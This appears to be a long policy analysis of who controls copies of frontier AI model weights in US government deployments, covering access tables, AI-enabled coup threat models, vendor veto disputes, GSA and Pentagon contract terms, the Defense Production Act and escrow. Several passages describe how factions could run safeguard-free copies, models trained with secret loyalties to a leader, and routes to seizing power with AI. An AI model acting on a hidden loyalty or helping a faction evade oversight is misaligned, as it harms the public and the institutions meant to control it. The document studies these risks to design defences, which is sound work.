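In this table, "the government as a whole" means the government acting through its proper channels, with its offices cooperating. A faction may be inside an agency, the vendor, or a cloud or platform company. Cloud and platform administrators can have more access than any official. D marks an answer documented by a court finding or published record, A marks one asserted by a party, and I marks one inferred from how such systems usually work.

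| Copy | Government as a whole | Vendor | Faction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's original, which remains under every arrangement | Only with the vendor's help or a legal order (I). The vendor's staff would notice (I). | Yes, without outside help (D for Anthropic, I for others). Probably nobody outside the company would notice (I). | Probably, if it includes people who can reach both the weights and the computers (I). The vendor's security staff might notice (I). |
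| Classified cloud, vendor shut out (Claude Gov) | Yes, with the cloud company's help (I). Anthropic would not notice (D). | Not remotely (D). Its engineers would need the Pentagon to let them in (A), so the Pentagon would probably notice (I). | Probably, with a server administrator and whoever holds the keys (I). Anyone else who reads the records might notice (I). |
| Classified cloud, vendor runs the safeguards (OpenAI's Pentagon agreement) | Probably, with the cloud company's help (I). OpenAI would notice jobs that pass its classifiers (A), but perhaps not a second copy (I). | Possibly, if its staff can both loosen the classifiers and send requests (I). The Pentagon might notice if it logs such changes (I). | Probably, with a server administrator (I). OpenAI's cleared staff might notice, unless they belong to the faction (I). |
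| Agency hardware (o3 at Los Alamos) | Yes, and without OpenAI's help unless OpenAI holds the key (I). OpenAI would not notice (I). | Not over the internet (D). Staff on site would need the laboratory's help (I), so the laboratory would notice (I). | Probably, with the machine's administrators and any key holder (I). Anyone else who checks the job records might notice (I). |
| Company platform (Palantir's AIP) | Yes, with help from Palantir or the cloud company (I). The model's vendor would probably not notice (I). | Probably not without help from Palantir or the cloud company (I), which would then know (I). | Probably, with one administrator who can use the platform's account (I). The cloud company might see the requests but not who sent them (I). |
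| Agency portal (GenAI.mil) | Probably, with help from whoever hosts the models (I). The host would notice (I). | Yes, if the vendor's own cloud hosts the model (I). The Pentagon would probably not notice (I). | Probably, with a portal administrator or the host's staff (I). Another office might notice if it receives the logs (I). |

The first row is easy to forget because a contract usually limits what the customer does with the model, not what the vendor does on its own computers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) cites a documented example. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking skills. It kept "helpful-only" versions of the model, which lack the usual safeguards, and used one to test how much the model helped people with virology protocols. That was legitimate safety research, but it shows that such copies exist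 and the vendor can run them.

All the documented answers are about what vendors can do or see. The OpenAI row depends largely on the company's own account. Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, notes OpenAI's claim that it had secured all the safety terms Anthropic wanted plus additional guardrails, but that claim doesn't establish who has which permissions. Nothing in the faction column is documented, so for each "probably" there, an auditor should ask the organisation concerned for a list of roles and permissions.

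Cloud and platform companies deserve as much attention as the agency. A faction at a cloud company might not need anyone from the government or the vendor, because the company's own staff run the servers. Toh and Mullins write that taxpayers paid to develop the Maven platform, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Palantir's staff therefore probably have more control over Maven than a contractor would over a government-owned system.

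An agency can block normal access to a model while leaving the copy in place. After President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February 2026, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude immediately and the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Until a copy is removed, there may be hardly any ordinary users left to notice that somebody is still running it.

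### The smallest sufficient group

The smallest sufficient group is the fewest people or offices whose cooperation is enough to run an ungated copy. An analyst can find it by listing what the group would need, such as a machine that can load the model, the keys to the weights, and control of the logs, and then listing everyone who could provide each item. The group is the smallest set that includes at least one name from every item's list, or two names where a rule requires two people.

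If one office controls the machine, the keys and the logs, it could run an ungated copy alone, but if three independent bodies control them, all three would have to cooperate. The auditor has to count the bodies needed for each route to each copy and take the lowest number, since a faction would choose the easiest route.

In an invented example, a customs agency runs a model in its own data centre. Under the contract, the computing office runs the machine, the security office holds the key and the audit office keeps the logs. The auditor then finds that the computing office has two things the contract doesn't mention: a spare key, in case of a fire at the security office, and an unencrypted test copy from the pilot project, on a server whose logs the computing office keeps itself.

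| Copy and route | Machine | Key | Logs | Smallest sufficient group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main copy, as in the contract | Computing | Security | Audit | 3 offices |
| Main copy, with the spare key | Computing | Computing or security | Audit | 2 offices |
| Test copy | Computing | None needed | Computing | 1 office |

The agency would have reported that three offices must cooperate to run an ungated copy, but one could do it alone. Deleting the test copy would raise the number needed to two, and moving the spare key to an independent body would raise it to three. Neither change would take much effort, so it makes sense to look for forgotten copies before negotiating elaborate new approvals.

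The auditor should count people as well as offices. If any one of the computing office's administrators can start the test copy and edit its logs, the smallest sufficient group is one person. The audit office adds little protection if it stores the logs but never reads them.

### Three offices under one superior

Counting offices assumes that each makes up its own mind. Suppose three independent offices would each agree to an improper request one time in ten. The chance that all three agree is:

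0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand

Now suppose they share a superior, who would order the improper use one time in ten, and each office obeys four times in five:

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.051, or about one in twenty

The risk is about fifty times higher, even though the offices and the separation of duties are the same. If the offices always obeyed their superior, the risk would be one in ten, the same as with only one office. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why three offices under one superior may count as one.

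Subordinates sometimes refuse orders. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when various commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. AI could make such refusals rarer. An essay from the Institute for Law & AI argues that AI could insert a president's preferences into decisions throughout the executive branch, which would make unified control practical for the first time. If three offices let software approve requests, and one superior writes the software's instructions, that superior effectively controls all three approvals.

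An auditor can record both numbers, for example "three offices, one chain of command". An office is more independent if its superior can neither appoint nor dismiss its head, and if its staff can report to a court or legislature without permission. Private companies need the same scrutiny. A cloud company may not be fully independent of a vendor it partly owns, and the same is true of two contractors that depend on the same customer.

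### Exclusive access and AI-enabled coups

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power illegally by using AI to do work that would once have needed many people. The most detailed account is *AI-enabled coups* by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), a Forethought report. Even dictators need other people's cooperation, and the report argues that AI could remove that need. Its argument concerns systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

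They see three main dangers. Leaders could replace their staff with AI that obeys only them. Somebody could train a secret loyalty into models that other institutions then use. And a few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. This last danger grows if rising costs leave only a few developers, and if one of them pulls ahead by using AI to speed up its research. Its chief executive, or a government official, could then cite security or productivity as a reason to restrict the best model to a handful of people.

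An ungated copy of a model does not necessarily give its holder exclusive access. If an office secretly ran an ungated copy of a model that millions of people already use, its opponents could use the same model to defend themselves. This is probably true of the copies of Claude and o3 that the US government has received, since many other people use versions of those models. A vendor's unreleased model is more worrying because access to it can be both ungated and exclusive. A recent executive order may also briefly put parts of the government in that position, since according to Forethought it gives them privileged access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

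Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider leaders inside AI projects the greatest risk for secret loyalties. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how developers use their own models, describes a related scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system and begin to use it for their own ends. Whether they could do this depends on the vendor's internal controls. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) summarises what Anthropic has published about its own controls. Anthropic requires more than one person to approve access to its most sensitive assets, but it designed its protections to stop non-state outsiders and unsophisticated insiders. A chief executive working with a senior security engineer would be much harder to stop. If the approval rule holds, the smallest group at a vendor that could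 run an ungated copy is at least two people, but nobody outside the company can confirm that it holds.

Controlling who holds the weights would not protect against a secret loyalty, because the loyalty would already be in them at delivery, like the "model poisoning" the government's lawyers warned of.

One reader of the report asked why developers train helpful-only models at all. Another participant thought developers could probably do without permanent ones by fine-tuning a version for each safety test and deleting its weights afterwards. That would leave fewer dangerous copies, though anyone who could fine-tune the original could make another. A different reader was as afraid of hackers as of leaders, since a hacker might impersonate a trusted person. Stolen credentials can make the smallest sufficient group smaller than it looks, because the account's owner doesn't have to cooperate or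 even know. Another reader warned that leaders who take the danger seriously may respond by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies. An overseer appointed this way makes the list longer but isn't independent of those leaders.

A later reply, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* (2026), argues that Mythos reduces the "minimum viable coalition" for targeted disruption, because a model that finds and exploits software flaws by itself replaces a team of specialists. Anthropic gave selected companies early access so they could fix their systems first. The post calls this responsible but points out that one private company was deciding who could defend themselves. It predicts that plotters will pressure, co-opt or infiltrate whoever controls access. Plotters could therefore target a vendor that acts as gatekeeper and try to capture any power it holds over a government's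 copy.

This argument rests on scenarios, since nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup. Its historical support is that some ordinary coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. A language model does not supply troops, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about cases where one project is far ahead of its rivals or the military has deployed fully autonomous weapons. For today's government copies, a smaller danger is more likely, such as an office secretly searching private files for critics of a minister. The same count of people and offices applies to both dangers.

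### Whether a vendor should be able to refuse

In a memorandum, Emil Michael accused Anthropic of seeking "an operational veto" through its contract terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company in February 2026 that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the Pentagon. These complaints reflect a serious argument that elected governments must control military tools.

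In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that the law should decide what the military may do with a model, because Congress is elected and passes laws, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is neither elected nor accountable to the public. Thompson also took up Amodei's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. In a passage that Gruber (2026) quotes, he argued that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States would have every incentive to destroy the company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* questions whether private companies should have sole control of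 such powerful technology.

Anthropic had a veto only in the sense that it could refuse a contract. It could not stop a running copy of Claude Gov, and Amodei said publicly that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic added that, to its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) notes that usage restrictions are extremely common and that a buyer who dislikes them can find another supplier.

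That answer was weaker when Claude was the only model on the military's classified networks. The Pentagon also relied on Anthropic for regular updates, as the D.C. Circuit noted in an April ruling reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). A customer with no alternative may have to treat a vendor's contract terms almost as orders. At the hearing in May, the government's side also raised the worry that the software might contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government. This is a fair complaint about disclosure, and a vendor could address it by listing the tasks it has trained a model to refuse.

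Those who want a second party to be able to refuse are doubtful that the law is a sufficient limit. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Even Thompson concedes that the National Security Agency has interpreted its legal powers aggressively, and that one might have hoped telecom companies would take a stand like Anthropic's. Wiblin, a podcast host, replied to Thompson and other critics that people may weigh a democratic process against the result it would produce. But Thompson's question remains, because someone has to decide which results are bad enough to justify refusing, and a company's board has no mandate to do so.

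Thompson defends the elected government's authority, which a faction doesn't have. If a vendor blocks an air strike that the lawful chain of command has ordered, it overrides the people the public elected. If it blocks an office that is secretly compiling files on the minister's critics, it helps to protect them. But the two requests can look alike to a vendor.

Vendors are also poorly placed to notice abuse. Forethought points out that government contracts often require zero data retention, so the company keeps no prompts or answers. A right to refuse a use does little good if the company learns of that use only afterwards or not at all.

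The vendor is not necessarily safer than the government. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI risk, describes a hypothetical company so far ahead that the police and the military depend entirely on its models. If those models were loyal to the chief executive, the government would in effect be employing double agents. The company could also keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons. A strong vendor veto would give such a company even more power.

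Toh and Mullins, like the Pentagon, dislike depending on vendors, but they propose a different remedy. They want the government to rebuild its capacity to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI systems, especially the data models use, because a military that mostly rents access has limited control over what it uses. More expertise would help the government check vendors' claims. But if the government also put the machine, the keys and the logs under one department, it would reduce its dependence on vendors by shrinking the smallest group sufficient to run an ungated copy.

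The D.C. Circuit's September ruling settles for now who may exclude a vendor, but the parties to a new contract can still decide who must approve a new copy of the weights.

The case for elected control is strongest for individual operations, where delay can lead to deaths and a vendor knows little about the circumstances. It is much weaker for making, moving or altering copies. Those steps are rarer and usually less urgent, and a second party can judge them without knowing military secrets.

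### Control that neither side holds alone

A contract can let the agency decide which lawful jobs to run on an approved copy, with a record sent to an outside office and no say for the vendor. It can also require anyone who wants to start another copy, move one or fine-tune one to get approval from more than one body, for example the agency, the vendor and an oversight office that answers to the legislature.

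If all three must approve, each has a veto, including the vendor. The process is also fragile. If each body is available 99% of the time, and their absences are unrelated, all three are available together:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.970, or 97% of the time

An urgent request would then get stuck on about 11 days a year. If any two approvals are enough, the figure is:

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 0.9997

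That leaves the agency without two available bodies for less than three hours a year. The agency and the oversight office could go ahead over the vendor's objection, but the agency still could not act alone. However, running the copy would take only two bodies instead of three. For a copy that could do great harm, it may be better to require all three and accept the delay.

The rule needs technical enforcement, because an administrator with unencrypted weights and a spare server can ignore a rule that exists only on paper. Encrypting the weights and splitting the key among the three bodies would provide some. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar list technically enforced terms of service among the protections that one leader cannot remove alone. Anthropic's usage policy would not count, because it is purely contractual.

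The oversight office may be the hardest part to get right. Forethought notes that legislatures often lack both access to classified work and the capacity to oversee it. It proposes comprehensive logs of government AI use, software that alerts a court or a congressional committee to suspicious activity, and more auditors for national security work. Until an office has staff with security clearances who understand the system, it will probably approve whatever the agency sends, leaving the agency in sole control despite the two-of-three rule.

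Another objection is that divided control slows a country down while its rivals move ahead. Forethought takes this seriously and prefers safeguards that don't significantly reduce what the government can do with AI. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) rejects the objection, arguing that the United States cannot beat China at centralisation and should build on the pluralism that an authoritarian state cannot copy. That argument is about national strategy and offers little help to an officer who needs an answer tonight. A better reply is to require joint approval only for new, moved and altered copies, which leaves the running copy available.

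None of these measures covers the vendor's original copy of the model. Planned Obsolescence suggests keeping several companies at the same level, so that none has exclusive access to the best capabilities, but acknowledges that this is hard to arrange and that a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. More modestly, an outside auditor could check who at the vendor can access the weights of its unreleased and helpful-only models, and whether the rule requiring more than one person's approval also applies to the chief executive. The auditor should also report to someone outside the agency that buys the model, since a faction there might want the same access.

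## Reading the federal contract terms and the powers that override them

A rule that several bodies must approve each new copy of the weights works only if somebody writes it into a contract, and most federal buyers start from standard terms. The General Services Administration (GSA) produced three versions of such terms for AI in 2026, and the Pentagon has its own rules. Hardly any of this text mentions weights, so a reader has to work out who may hold them from provisions on licences, deliverables and data.

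### Where to look in a contract

A federal AI contract is usually a stack of documents: an order, standard clauses that may appear only as numbers, the vendor's licence, a security plan and any later modifications. It saves time to read them in roughly this order:

1. The modifications, newest first. The Pentagon numbers them in sequence (the disputed OpenAI document, P00003, is an example), so a gap in the numbers means that a document is missing.
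2. The order-of-precedence term, which settles which document prevails when two conflict.
3. The list of deliverables. If it contains only "access" or a subscription, the agency probably has no right to a copy. "Install" or "deliver" suggests that it does.
4. The licence, for who may use the model, by what route and for how long.
5. The hosting and security documents, for who administers the storage and holds the keys.
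6. The terms on custom work and on the end of the contract.

An auditor should also write down what is missing, such as any duty on the agency to delete its copy when the licence ends.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from, so its proposed AI clause, 552.239-7001, could apply to much of the civilian government. GSA released the first draft on 6 March 2026, after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". Industry objected, and GSA published a much-changed draft on 17 June. Neither draft had legal force. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) describes the June draft as a way to gather comments before any further action.

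The March column below comes from the draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The June column relies on two law firms' summaries, Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). For custom work, records and deletion, it relies mainly on PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026), a brief digest that is no substitute for the text of the clause.

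| Term | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Irrevocable during the contract, for any lawful government purpose | Irrevocable during the work, but only for the purposes and scope of the contract or order |
| Custom work | The government owns it; the vendor keeps the base model | The same |
| Records | The government owns logs of its use; the contractor keeps evidence for 90 days after a security incident | The 90-day rule remains |
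| Deletion | The contractor deletes government data and custom work at the end, and certifies it | The same |
| Decommissioning costs | The contractor pays reasonable costs, without a cap, if the agency ends the contract over GSA's rules on bias | The contractor pays only if it fails to fix the problem after written notice, and up to a cap |

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA issued the final version as a class deviation, a change to its buying rules that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October 2026. It caps decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, so a vendor that loses an $8 million order owes at most $2 million. Will's account of the changes does not mention the licence, custom work or deletion, but this is only weak evidence that the June terms on these survived,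 so anyone auditing a contract would need to read those paragraphs in the edition it incorporates.

The final terms that affect custody include the government's right to suspend its use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. This right may not include the power to shut down the copy. The contractor must also report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's safeguards. Such a report could reveal an unannounced switch to a less restricted version, but it goes to the government, and the office that receives it may be the one that asked for the change.

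The third concerns subcontractors. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that in June the obligations had to pass down the entire supply chain. The final text defines a subcontractor as a firm that processes, transmits or handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Nvidia had asked for this approach. One of its executives wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The definition makes sense for protecting data, but it leaves a gap in protecting weights. A company that stores a backup of the model but never receives a prompt apparently falls outside it, although the company's administrators may be able to copy the weights.

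The drafts' record-keeping rules are also lopsided. Under the March text, contractors had to keep people from viewing government data wherever possible, log any exceptions and show the government those logs. They also had to give the agency tools to keep its own detailed records. The agency could therefore monitor the vendor's staff, but nobody outside the agency had a right to see what the agency's staff did with the model.

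### Why an "irrevocable" licence does not include the weights

The word "irrevocable" alarmed vendors in March. In a licence, it means that the vendor cannot withdraw permission, even if it dislikes what the customer is doing. The term doesn't determine what the customer receives.

The rest of the March licence supports this reading. It lasted only "for the duration of this contract" and let the government operate and access the system "through agreed-upon methods", which for most buyers means a web page or an API. The vendor kept ownership of the system and the base model, and the licence did not require it to hand over any files. The June draft went further and, according to Crowell & Moring, expressly exempted contractors from disclosing model weights.

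An agency could still argue that it is entitled to delivery of the weights. The March licence included a right to integrate the system with government systems "as necessary". If a government system has no outside connection, a local copy of the model may be the only way to integrate the two. The argument is fairly weak, since the parties would first have to agree on that method of access, but the licence can rule it out with one sentence: "This licence does not entitle the government to receive or copy model weights unless the order lists them as a deliverable."

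The March licence would have changed the safeguards more than the custody of the weights. It would have barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but it stated that this did not require retraining or altering the weights. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* infers that GSA was aiming at filters applied while the model runs, and warns that the distinction between filters and weights may be thin in practice. Of the three layers of safeguard, the usage policy would have been overridden, a classifier enforcing it would probably have had to be removed, and trained refusals could have stayed. Venable's list of the rights in the June licence does not include the ban on refusals.

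### What fine-tuning could change

The government's best claim to a set of weights comes from custom work. The March draft defined "Custom Development" to include changes made to a model by training or fine-tuning it for the government under the contract. The government would own these changes outright, and the contractor would have to dedicate the "customized or enhanced models" to the government's exclusive use.

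Suppose a customs agency pays a vendor to fine-tune a model on ten years of seizure reports. The agency owns the customised model, and the vendor owns the base model. If the vendor changed all the weights, both models are in the same file, and neither party can hand over its share without the other's. An owner can normally demand its property, so the agency might claim the whole file. The vendor would reply that the definition excludes intellectual property that existed before the contract. The draft did not settle this. By default, the contractor would delete the custom work at the end of the contract unless the government directed otherwise in writing, so the agency might own a model for three years without ever having a copy.

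The technical method can largely avoid the problem. Instead of changing all the weights, engineers can leave them alone and train a small add-on, called an adapter. Take one block of weights with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns:

8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 numbers

A common kind of adapter replaces the change to that block with two narrow strips, here 16 numbers wide:

16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 numbers, or about 0.4% of the block

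The vendor can deliver the adapter without revealing the base model. The agency then owns and can hold the adapter, but the adapter works only with that base model, so the agency still needs the vendor or another lawful copy of the model to run it. An order for fine-tuning should therefore specify the method, whether the result is an adapter or a complete model, who stores it, and what licence to the base model comes with it.

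### The White House memorandum and the Pentagon's instruction

GSA was partly carrying out White House policy. Memorandum M-25-22, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, covers how civilian agencies buy AI. Under it, agencies should settle rights in data and intellectual property, stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and avoid depending on one supplier. To that end, it encourages terms that make data and models portable. An agency could cite this when asking for its adapter or even a full copy of the model, but the memorandum leaves the terms to negotiation and gives nobody a right to weights. It also exempts national security systems, so it doesn't govern Claude Gov or OpenAI's classified deployment.

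In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed Pentagon officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. Anthropic refused this demand. The language concerns what the military may do with a model, so a vendor could accept it and still keep every copy on its own servers.

Hegseth's instruction to put the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release may matter more for custody. A faster cycle leaves an auditor more test copies and retired versions to track, and less time to check them.

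GSA's March draft applied the Pentagon's standard to civilian purchases, such as a chatbot to summarise correspondence, and for a few months the two policies seemed likely to merge. GSA pulled back from that standard in its June draft. Anyone who knows only the Pentagon's rule, or only the March draft, will therefore misjudge a civilian contract signed this winter.

### The military's rules on software and technical data

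The Pentagon has detailed rules on what rights it gets in software and technical data. Under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, contracting officers switched to revised rules on 1 February 2026, so older contracts may incorporate different wording. The long-standing scheme depends on whether a product is commercial and, if not, on who paid to develop it:

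| Kind of product | What the government may do |
|---|---|
| Commercial software | Whatever the vendor's licence allows |
| Non-commercial software, developed at private expense | Use it under tight limits, in principle on one computer at a time |
| Non-commercial, with mixed funding | Use it for government purposes, and share it with contractors for those purposes |
| Non-commercial, developed entirely at government expense | Use and share it without restriction |

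A frontier model that a company also sells to the public is probably commercial, so the vendor's licence governs. Under the traditional rules on commercial software, a contractor also need not provide technical information that it doesn't customarily give the public, unless it agrees to. A vendor that has never released its weights therefore has a good argument that it need not provide them.

Weights may not count as software at all. The traditional definition covers programs, source code and related material that would let someone recreate the software, and it excludes databases. Weights resemble part of a program because the model needs them to run, but they are also a very large table of numbers that a program reads, like a database, and so are perhaps technical data. Software and technical data carry different rights, so a contract should define weights by name and state which rules apply.

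Government funding could affect the government's rights when a model is fine-tuned for the military. The rules have traditionally assessed funding separately for each component that can be separated. If the Pentagon paid for an adapter, the adapter could count as a government-funded component alongside a privately funded base model. A fully fine-tuned model is harder to divide into components.

The government can also have broad rights in something that no contract requires the vendor to hand over. If a contract includes a traditional deferred-ordering clause, the Pentagon has up to three years after the main work ends to demand data or software generated under that contract. The clause might cover a fine-tuned model that nobody listed as a deliverable, but it should not cover the base model, which the vendor built beforehand.

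Much of this may not apply to the best-known deals. OpenAI's prototype contract is an "other transaction" agreement, and the standard data-rights clauses apply to such an agreement only if the parties include them.

### Precedence terms and later modifications

A clause elsewhere in the contract documents may override a limit that a vendor has negotiated. GSA's March draft treated its own clause as part of the schedule of supplies and services, which ranks first in the standard order of precedence for commercial contracts. The draft clause also overrode any conflicting policy or commercial agreement of the contractor or its suppliers. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, concluded that limits on lawful use in a vendor's standard terms would likely be ineffective. The final clause also prevails over conflicting vendor terms, including click-through agreements.

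Where the parties write a limit can therefore matter as much as its wording. Under the March draft, the clause would have overridden a ban on tracking protesters in the vendor's online usage policy. But the draft also let the parties to an order jointly revise its paragraphs on the licence, custom work and deletion. If they had written the same ban into the order as a revision of the licence paragraph, it would probably have remained in force, because it would have changed the clause instead of contradicting it.

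The parties can also change the contract later, but ordinary commercial terms require both to agree in writing, so the government normally cannot rewrite the licence alone. Its bargaining power can make that consent nearly automatic. Bradley (2026) warned in the spring that companies on GSA's main catalogue of suppliers would have 60 days to accept the new AI clause or risk losing their contracts. If GSA issued the update containing the clause on 6 November, as scheduled, and kept the 60-day limit, companies have until 5 January 2027 to accept. GSA (2026) lets the contracting officer decide whether to apply changes in its regulations to contracts already awarded.

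Contract modifications are a worry for custody because they take so few people. One contracting officer and one authorised person at the vendor can remove a limit that their organisations spent months negotiating. At least on paper, those two could be the smallest sufficient group. A contract can make this harder by requiring that an inspector general receive any change to the terms on copies, keys or records, say, ten days before it takes effect. The two signatories could try to delete that requirement as well, but they would first have to give notice of the deletion.

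### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Anthropic had until 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Amodei replied publicly that the government was threatening to label the company a security risk and, at the same time, to treat its model as essential to national security. The Pentagon then turned to the supply-chain designations, so no court had to decide what the Act allows.

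Section 101 contains the relevant power, which has two parts. The president can require a company to accept defence contracts it is capable of performing and to perform them ahead of other work. The president can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as national defence requires. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A company that complies is protected from liability to customers whose contracts it breaks as a result.

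The Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of priority orders a year, mostly for ordinary military supplies, and marks each with a DO or DX rating. An auditor should check whether an AI contract carries either rating.

The government could most easily compel a vendor to provide the model it already supplies, on the same servers, without the usage policy, because the vendor can plainly perform that order. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", and a vendor would argue that its usage policy is such a term. The government would answer that the phrase is about prices and payment, and that a vendor which has already negotiated special terms for the military has no fixed policy. The regulations also let Commerce direct a supplier to accept an order it could otherwise reject. The government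 would have a reasonable chance of winning this dispute.

Compelling delivery of weights is harder, although the Act helps the government by defining materials broadly, to include products and technical information ancillary to their use. The regulations allow a supplier to refuse an order for something it does not supply. A vendor that sells only API access could refuse on that ground, but one that has already put its model into a classified cloud could hardly claim that it never supplies the files. A company can also refuse orders for items it produces only for its own use and hasn't sold for two years, which would seem to describe an unreleased model.

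The Act's history also weakens the government's case. The original Act included a separate power to requisition property, which Congress let lapse in 1953. A court might infer that the government can still buy and have its orders filled first, but can't take an asset the owner won't sell. Even if the government won, it would probably have to pay, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution's ban on taking property without just compensation. Payment wouldn't restore the owner's sole custody of weights that had been copied.

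The third possible demand is to remove the safeguards. Switching off a classifier resembles changing how a service is provided. Retraining the model to stop refusing looks more like ordering a new product, and a vendor would argue that the Act governs who gets its products first, not what it invents. The government has a partial precedent from March 2020, when President Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors, a carmaker, accept contracts for ventilators. But the company was already preparing to build them, and it did not challenge the order in court. The government could also argue that a developer which keeps helpful-only versions for safety research can clearly supply a model that rarely refuses.

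A vendor could also argue that deciding what its model will and won't write is a form of expression, so an order to retrain it compels speech. It could add that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant a law about industrial supply to control the behaviour of AI systems. Both arguments are respectable, but neither is certain to win because judges often defer to the executive on national defence. Section 101 also excludes contracts of employment, so the government cannot use it to make a particular engineer do the training.

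The Act's information-gathering powers could also help an outside overseer. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used them to require developers of the most powerful models to report who owned and possessed the weights and how they protected them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a future government could require the same reports without taking custody of the weights.

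Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so a vendor that receives an order should first check that they are in force. A contract cannot exclude these powers, but it can require the vendor to send any compelled change to an inspector general as well as to its own lawyers, as far as secrecy rules allow. It can also split the key to a particular copy of the weights between the vendor and another body, so that the vendor cannot decrypt that copy alone, even under an order. Neither measure protects the vendor's original weights, which are the easiest target for an order because the vendor can always decrypt them.

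## Drafting an escrow clause

An agency that has only a right to use a model loses the service if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops offering the model. Buyers of ordinary software have a similar problem, and escrow is an established remedy. The supplier deposits important files with a third party, who releases them to the customer only if an agreed event occurs. Escrow of model weights could keep an agency's work going, but it would also create another complete copy that a faction could obtain.

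### How software escrow works

Software publishers usually deliver object code, which only a computer can read, and keep the source code that programmers need to fix or improve the program. DoD ESI's *Commercial Software Licensing* (2013), a training course from the Pentagon's scheme for buying commercial software, describes roughly this process:

1. The publisher, the agency and a neutral escrow agent sign an agreement that lists the release events.
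2. The publisher deposits the source code, and later its updates.
3. Somebody tests each deposit to make sure that it is a working version.
4. If a release event occurs, the agent gives the agency the code.
5. The agency uses the code under a licence that the parties agreed in advance.

Without the test, a missing component might go unnoticed until the publisher has gone and cannot supply it. In the course's process, the agency pays the licence fee only once the deposit complies. The agent's charges are small, at $1,700 per deposit and another $1,700 each year.

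The sample licence is free and perpetual, but the agency may use the released code only to maintain the program and keep it available to existing users. The licence has to accompany the deposit because, according to the Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025), software that the government receives is "of no value" without rights to use it, which is true only if users obey the licence.

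### Government provisions and proposals for weights

The best official American template is in *PGI 227.72*, the Pentagon's guidance for contracting officers on software rights. Under a "data escrow agreement", the government and the contractor choose a third party to hold software or technical data until a condition in the contract is met. The contracting officer must put both the escrow agreement and the government's licence rights into the contract. The guidance describes escrow as useful when delivery or access is impractical or too expensive, but not as preferable in every case. It covers non-commercial software, and a frontier model is probably commercial, so a drafter can borrow the structure but cannot cite it as a requirement.

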